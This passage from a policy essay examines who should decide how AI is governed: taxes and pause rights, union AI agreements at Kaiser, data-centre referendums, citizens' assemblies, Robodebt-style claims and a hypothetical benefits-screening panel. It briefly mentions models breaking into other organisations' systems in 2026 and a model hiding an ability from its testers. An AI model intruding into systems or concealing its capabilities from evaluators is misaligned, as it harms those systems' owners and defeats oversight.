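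In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) see the Trump administration's existing shareholdings as a precedent for Sanders's plan. A fund that a left-wing Congress created to protect workers could in turn serve the right, since it would pass intact to the next president.

### Taxes and a right to pause

The law professor Yonathan Arbel has proposed that the government tax AI companies and hold a legal right to pause them, instead of owning shares in them. Schneier and Nathan Sanders also want to separate raising money from controlling the companies. They mention a tax on the tokens that models process and Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use.

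In an emergency, a legal right to pause AI development would work better than owning shares. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies. This rule addresses the concern that a common owner would weaken competition, but it would also prevent the commission from making every developer slow down together. The commission's directors could delay one company's model while a rival released its own. An order under a pause law could stop both on the same day, and the companies could challenge it in court.

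Taxes on electricity use or tokens processed are more reliable than dividends because AI developers would owe them even while losing money. But the rates would have to be very high to match Sanders's promise. If American data centres used 200 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $2 billion, or about $6 per person. Raising $1,000 per person would take a tax of $1.70 per kilowatt-hour, many times what industrial customers normally pay for electricity. Companies would move their data centres abroad long before the tax reached that level.

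Taxing AI doesn't remove the government's dependence on it either. A government that collects $350 billion from an AI tax has the same reason to oppose a pause as one that receives $350 billion in dividends. The advantage of a tax is that it doesn't give the government a share price to protect or a board seat from which to run the company.

Arbel's plan would leave most decisions with the current owners. They would still choose which products to build, whom to sell them to and how quickly to replace staff, unless the danger was serious enough to justify a pause. A public model would give some customers another supplier, and a large public stake would give government appointees a vote on those choices. Neither would guarantee a say to the workers an AI system replaces or the people who live beside a data centre.

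## Who gets to decide, and how safety institutions would have to change

Workers and neighbours can gain a say over AI without owning any of it, but how much power they gain depends on the form it takes. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that decides how many nurses each ward needs. If managers only consult the nurses, the managers can still buy the software over their objections. If the nurses hold a veto, they can stop the purchase but can't make the hospital choose something better. If nurses and managers share the decision, neither side can act alone, and the nurses can propose a different system or different rules for using it.

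Timing matters as much as formal power. If nurses first hear of the software after the hospital has signed a five-year contract, they can influence little beyond the training sessions.

### Bargaining over AI at work

In August 2025, the American health care provider Kaiser Permanente agreed on a text about AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its workers. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, describe more than 150 hours of talks, which they were allowed to observe. The unions wanted a role from when managers defined a problem and began to consider solutions. Management doubted this was feasible, because some plans were confidential and many parts of the company made their own technology decisions.

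The two sides settled on a national task force with five union members and five managers. They also agreed to train about 3,500 existing departmental teams of frontline staff and managers to suggest uses for new technology.

The task force has equal numbers of union and management members but no veto, so workers gained well-informed consultation rather than an equal share in decisions. *AI and Technology* (2025), the text agreed by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, lets the task force discuss planned systems that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, bring in outside experts and make recommendations. Kaiser must tell the unions about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, but disputes about this fall under local contracts.

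Pressure has sometimes achieved more than formal powers. AI Now Institute reports that Kaiser nurses stopped the rollout of a system that underestimated how sick patients were, and forced the company to set up an oversight committee. Kaiser still uses other tools, and The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports complaints from call-centre nurses that monitoring and AI put speed and savings ahead of care. Kaiser's nurses belong to several unions, so their experience does not test the Alliance's agreement. In any case, Kochan and colleagues still listed launching the task force as future work that July.

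Some unions have won binding limits on how employers use AI. Eastern Illinois University promised in 2026 not to lay off union-represented staff "as a direct result" of using generative AI, according to the teachers' union AFT (2026). According to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026), seven workers at a Washington bookshop won a clause that lets AI enhance their work but not replace it. Such clauses amount to a veto over one use of AI. The university's promise is easier to get around, because an employer can blame a layoff on its budget or leave a post empty when someone retires.

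Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and membership doesn't guarantee that an employer will negotiate over AI. In *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026), a British Columbia union official says employers were "flat out refusing" to discuss AI because it was moving too fast, although film workers in the province have had AI protections for years. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (2026) recommends industry-wide bargaining and boards that set standards for each industry. Either could cover people whose workplace has no union.

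### Local votes on data centres

In November 2025, Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a $458 million tax incremental district for a data centre that will serve OpenAI and Oracle. Such a district uses the extra property tax from a development to pay some of the development's costs. Angry residents proposed an ordinance that would require voters' approval for future districts above a $10 million threshold. In April 2026, 66 percent of voters supported it, according to TMJ4 News' *Port Washington voters handily pass referendum giving them a voice*.

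The vote came too late to affect the project that prompted it, and Gigafact's *Did Port Washington voters stop a $458 million data center project?* (2026) explains that the existing subsidy stands. The ordinance also lets residents veto public funding but not construction, so a developer that pays its own costs can ignore it.

Both sides went to court. In September a judge dismissed the residents' challenge to the existing subsidy (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*). In October a regional chamber of commerce failed to overturn the new ordinance (Miston, 2026, *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*). In December a judge found that the city had mishandled a neighbour's request for records about the data centre and awarded the neighbour damages (Gaul, 2026, *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling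 against city validates their concerns*). Residents can hardly give meaningful consent to a project if their city withholds documents about it.

By mid-November 2026, American voters had decided 47 measures on data centres and chosen to limit development in 46 of them (McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The measures that passed on November 3 included five complete bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Residents of Frederick County, Maryland, could not vote on a data centre zone because a judge agreed with developers that the county's charter did not allow a referendum on it (Berg (2026), *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*).

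Local vetoes can also move the harm elsewhere. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the votes to anger over pollution and utility bills, which Black environmental organisers have fought for years. If wealthier towns refuse data centres, developers may turn to poorer ones that need the tax revenue. A state could reduce this problem by setting the same pollution limits and electricity charges everywhere. However, local votes on data centres do not decide what the models running in them may do.

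### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly gives randomly chosen people time and expert evidence, then asks them for recommendations. Ireland set one up in 2016 with 99 citizens and a Supreme Court judge as chair. The members spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides of the abortion question, and a majority voted to change the country's constitutional ban. A parliamentary committee studied the proposal, and in May 2018 about 66 percent of voters voted to remove the ban.

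The assembly could only advise, and parliament and the voters made the decisions. But the government had to respond publicly to each recommendation, whereas AI companies that consulted the public about their models' principles could ignore the answers without saying so. The selection process also needed checking. In 2018 the organisers removed seven members because a recruiter had not followed the rules for choosing them at random.

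This method suits questions of values that a legislature can settle in advance, such as whether police may use face recognition. It is less suited to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release next week. In 2024, Belgium convened a panel of 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI, but the panel too could only advise, and no referendum followed.

### Claims by people who have been harmed

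From 2015 Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to demand repayment of welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. The scheme would have counted her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight and billed her for benefits she had been entitled to.

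In 2019 the government conceded in a test case that this method was unlawful. A group action followed on behalf of hundreds of thousands of people. The government refunded or cancelled about A$1.7 billion in debts, paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

A successful legal claim gives people money and an official finding that someone wronged them, which no consultation can do. But it comes after the harm, in this case years after. Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic and no AI, was also unusually easy to challenge in a group claim because it applied the same unlawful formula to everyone. A model that makes a different mistake for each person would be harder to challenge, because each claimant might need separate evidence.

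A revised EU directive makes such claims easier for products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and allows judges to order companies to disclose evidence. Judges can also presume a product was defective when technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone who loses a benefit or a job through discrimination would need to rely on other laws.

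### AI Now's programme and the need for experts

AI Now's programme brings several of these powers together. Its five aims are to show how the AI industry works against ordinary people's interests, organise workers, pass "zero-trust" laws, connect experts with campaigners, and promote public innovation that doesn't depend on AI. Under the zero-trust laws, companies would have to prove that their systems work and do no harm. Councils of affected people would have a say in whether to use a system at all, and there would be a right to override its decisions.

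AI Now also wants to ban some uses of AI, such as denying health insurance claims or setting wages from surveillance data. It argues that bans need less regulatory capacity than audits, which have tended to strengthen the largest companies. Bans do need less capacity when the violation is clear. But if an insurer's doctor spends ten seconds on each claim and always accepts the model's advice, an inspector would have to examine the software and the office's records to decide whether the doctor or the model was denying the claims.

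The programme does call for public agencies with their own technical staff. According to AI Now, only two American agencies were known in January 2025 to have teams that could investigate AI-related violations, and both teams have since shrunk. Most people who know how to build a frontier model have worked for a developer, so an agency that refused to hire them would depend more on what companies chose to tell it. An agency could instead hire them on the condition that they sell their shares and stay out of cases involving their former employers.

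Hostility to the industry can also distort judgements about the technology. In 2025 AI Now described AI as a bubble with no profitable uses on the horizon, and said that models often failed at basic tasks. A regulator who accepted this would have been badly prepared for the summer of 2026, when models broke into other organisations' systems. AI Now's argument about who should decide doesn't depend on these claims, and AI Now itself says the argument holds whether or not the technology works well. Its councils would need advisers who can recognise dangerous abilities, including ones the company's critics had thought impossible.

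### Countries that host few developers

People in countries without large AI companies can rarely strike against a developer or vote on its data centre. In February 2026, research groups from India, Brazil and several other countries launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the AI summit in India. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists its first five projects: tests in many languages, a classification of gender-related harms, advice for governments that buy AI, better evaluation methods, and a study of AI in health care.

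One speaker at the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, showed why local knowledge matters. In some languages the phrase for "her waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water", so a model could miss a medical emergency. If a good set of medical tests cost $20,000 per language, testing models in the 50 African languages that the research group Masakhane works on would cost $1 million, and testing them in all 2,000 or so African languages would cost $40 million.

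The network has so far gained promises but little power. Microsoft spoke of investing in infrastructure and sharing data, and leading developers made voluntary commitments at the summit to share usage data and support multilingual tests. The launch summary gives no budget or guaranteed computing time for the network. As a group of research organisations, the network has no vote over a developer's release or another country's rules. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said his country was the only member from the Global South among the international AI safety institutes.

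The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal position. The General Assembly, where poorer countries have votes, appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with limits on how many can share a nationality. The members serve as individuals, and their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel cannot lend a computing cluster to researchers in Nairobi or stop a model. Its value to poorer countries is in providing evidence they could not afford to gather alone.

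*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that poorer countries should pay for safety capacity because failures would cost them more. It cites a 2022 ransomware attack that cost Costa Rica about 2.4 percent of its yearly output. Its figure for Africa is less reliable. It puts the cost of cybercrime there in 2021 at $4.12 billion, or 10 percent of output, but the continent's economy was worth well over $2 trillion, so the share was below 1 percent.

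A country could get more influence by buying jointly with its neighbours. Suppose ten governments each plan to spend $5 million on AI for clinics. A developer might ignore any one of them, but it would have more reason to allow independent tests in local languages if a joint $50 million contract depended on it. The governments would still have power only as customers, and only over the products they buy.

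### Five changes to safety institutions

Public safety institutes, private evaluators and developers' own safety teams decide which harms to test for and who sees the results. Many of them depend on a few funders, and most company safety frameworks leave out discrimination. Other industries have dealt with similar problems, though their approaches had drawbacks.

Disclosing funding is the easiest change. Wiaterek and colleagues' article includes a disclosure that its publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives unrestricted money from Google, and American drug companies must report their payments to doctors to a public database. Diversifying funding is harder. Suppose an evaluator gets $7 million of its $10 million budget from one donor, then adopts a rule that no donor may supply more than 40 percent. If its other income stays at $3 million, it can accept only $2 million from the main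 donor, and its budget falls by half. A mix of public and industry money would help fill the gap. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980 to study pollution from vehicles, has traditionally received about half its core funding from the US government and half from vehicle makers.

Recusal rules keep people out of decisions that affect their own wealth. American law makes it a crime for a federal official to take part in a matter in which they or their spouse have a financial interest, unless an exemption applies. A similar rule at an AI evaluator would cover shares in the developer, recent employment there and close relatives on the developer's staff. In a small field, this can remove much of the expertise. If only 12 people can judge a test and seven have ties to the developer, recusal leaves five. The evaluator could let the seven answer technical questions but not vote, and publish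 its reasons for any exception.

Auditors need access that the audited company can't withdraw after a bad report. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Compulsory fees pay for most of its budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. An AI equivalent would oversee far fewer companies and could be much smaller. Its auditors would need the version of the model that customers use, the records of its training and the right to publish their findings. Giving more people access creates more ways to steal a model, so the auditors might have to do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises.

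People affected by AI could supply evidence that no laboratory test would produce. Britain has collected reports of suspected side effects from medicines since 1964, first from doctors and later also from patients. A safety institute could collect reports about AI the same way, in several languages, and pay some of the people who report harm to help design new tests. It would need staff to sort through many mistaken or duplicate reports, and people would soon stop reporting if nobody answered.

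Frontier safety frameworks could also include thresholds for discrimination. Under a guideline that American agencies adopted in 1978, a hiring test raises suspicion if one group's pass rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. If half of white applicants pass, at least 40 percent of Black applicants should. A developer can't check every possible use of a general model, but it could test a few common ones, such as ranking job applicants, and refuse to sell the model for any use in which it failed. The tests would require sensitive data about people's race or disability, and small samples would produce some false alarms. The results would also depend on which measure of discrimination the developer chose.

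### A model that screens benefit claims

A hypothetical state agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year, 90,000 of them from eligible people. It wants a model that approves simple claims at once and sends the rest to a caseworker, whose review delays payment by about four weeks. The model is not allowed to refuse a claim.

The agency shares control over the project with a panel of 12: four recent claimants drawn by lot, four caseworkers chosen by their union, two managers and two independent engineers. Pennsylvania has a partial precedent. According to AI Now, a union there negotiated a worker board to oversee generative AI in public services, though the board represents staff, not claimants.

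| Question | Who has the power |
|---|---|
| Who sets the tests? | The panel, by majority vote; it can exceed the legal minimum but not lower it |
| Who sees the results? | Everyone sees error rates for each group; the panel, agency and regulator see the full report |
| Who can stop the model? | The head of the agency at once; the panel for up to 60 days; the regulator for good |
| Who can appeal? | A claimant, to a new caseworker and then a tribunal; the supplier, to a court if the regulator bans its model |

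The supplier can comment on the tests but has no vote. The public report leaves out details that would help people cheat.

Before the model handles any new claims, an independent evaluator tests it on old claims for which the agency knows the right answer, including 18,000 from eligible people.

| Language of the claim | Eligible claimants | Wrongly sent for review | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
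| English | 16,000 | 480 | 3% |
| Another language | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |
| All | 18,000 | 660 | 3.7% |

The model would pass a test that only required an overall error rate below 5 percent. It would also pass the four-fifths guideline, because it immediately approves 91 percent of eligible people who apply in another language, compared with 97 percent of those who apply in English. But eligible people who apply in another language are three times as likely to be wrongly delayed by a month. If 10,000 of them apply each year, the model would wrongly delay 900, compared with 300 at the 3 percent error rate for English applications.

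Engineers can calculate these figures, but they have no special authority to choose between them. Claimants who have gone a month without money may insist that no group's error rate exceed one and a half times another's. The model fails that test, so the supplier would have to improve it, or the agency would have to send every claim in another language straight to a caseworker. The second option would make all 10,000 of those applicants wait, so the claimants on the panel would probably reject it.

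Suppose the supplier fixes the problem and the agency starts using the model. Each person whose claim goes to review learns which facts triggered the review and how to correct them. The evaluator also adds some wrongly flagged test cases to the caseworkers' files to check whether caseworkers still think for themselves. Whenever the supplier changes the model, the evaluator repeats the tests.

If the evaluation costs $500,000, paying 12 panel members $250 a day for ten days brings the total to $530,000. If the model saves 15 minutes of a caseworker's time, at $50 an hour, on each of 100,000 claims a year, the agency saves $1.25 million a year and gains $720,000 in the first year. An agency with only 5,000 claims would save $62,500 a year and could not afford the $530,000 on its own. Small agencies would have to share one evaluation or keep using caseworkers.

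### Speed, capture and technical knowledge

Companies object that participation takes too long. At Kaiser, the whole round of bargaining took nearly 11 months, according to company executives Holmes and Peasnall (2026) in *Alliance union agreements ratified*. Maui Now reports that it included two work stoppages, one of them a five-week strike. But the two sides had agreed on the AI text within about three months, so most of the delay had other causes. Kochan and colleagues add that excluding workers often causes the delays that managers hope to avoid.

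If the panel held up the benefits model for eight weeks, the agency would lose about $190,000 in savings. That is a modest cost for preventing hundreds of wrongful delays a year, but it would be too high if the panel repeated the work of a competent regulator and found nothing new. The head of the agency can stop the model without the panel's approval, so that nobody has to wait for a meeting in an emergency. The panel then takes part in deciding whether to restart it.

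Participation can also serve the people who already have power. A supplier could befriend panel members or offer them work, and a union could put its members' jobs ahead of claimants' needs. Choosing the claimant members by lot, replacing them every year and applying the same recusal rules to everyone would make this harder. No single group has a majority on the 12-member panel, so caseworkers who wanted to block a useful model would need allies. These safeguards don't help if the agency can abolish the panel, so a law should establish it.

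The objection that the public lacks technical knowledge is strongest for the dangers that worry safety researchers most. A randomly chosen citizen can't tell whether a model is hiding an ability from its testers, and shouldn't see instructions for making a pathogen, so specialists have to test for these dangers. The public can still decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, who bears the burden of caution and which official may stop a release. For everyday uses, affected people often know things that specialists don't, such as what a woman in labour would say to a clinic's chatbot.
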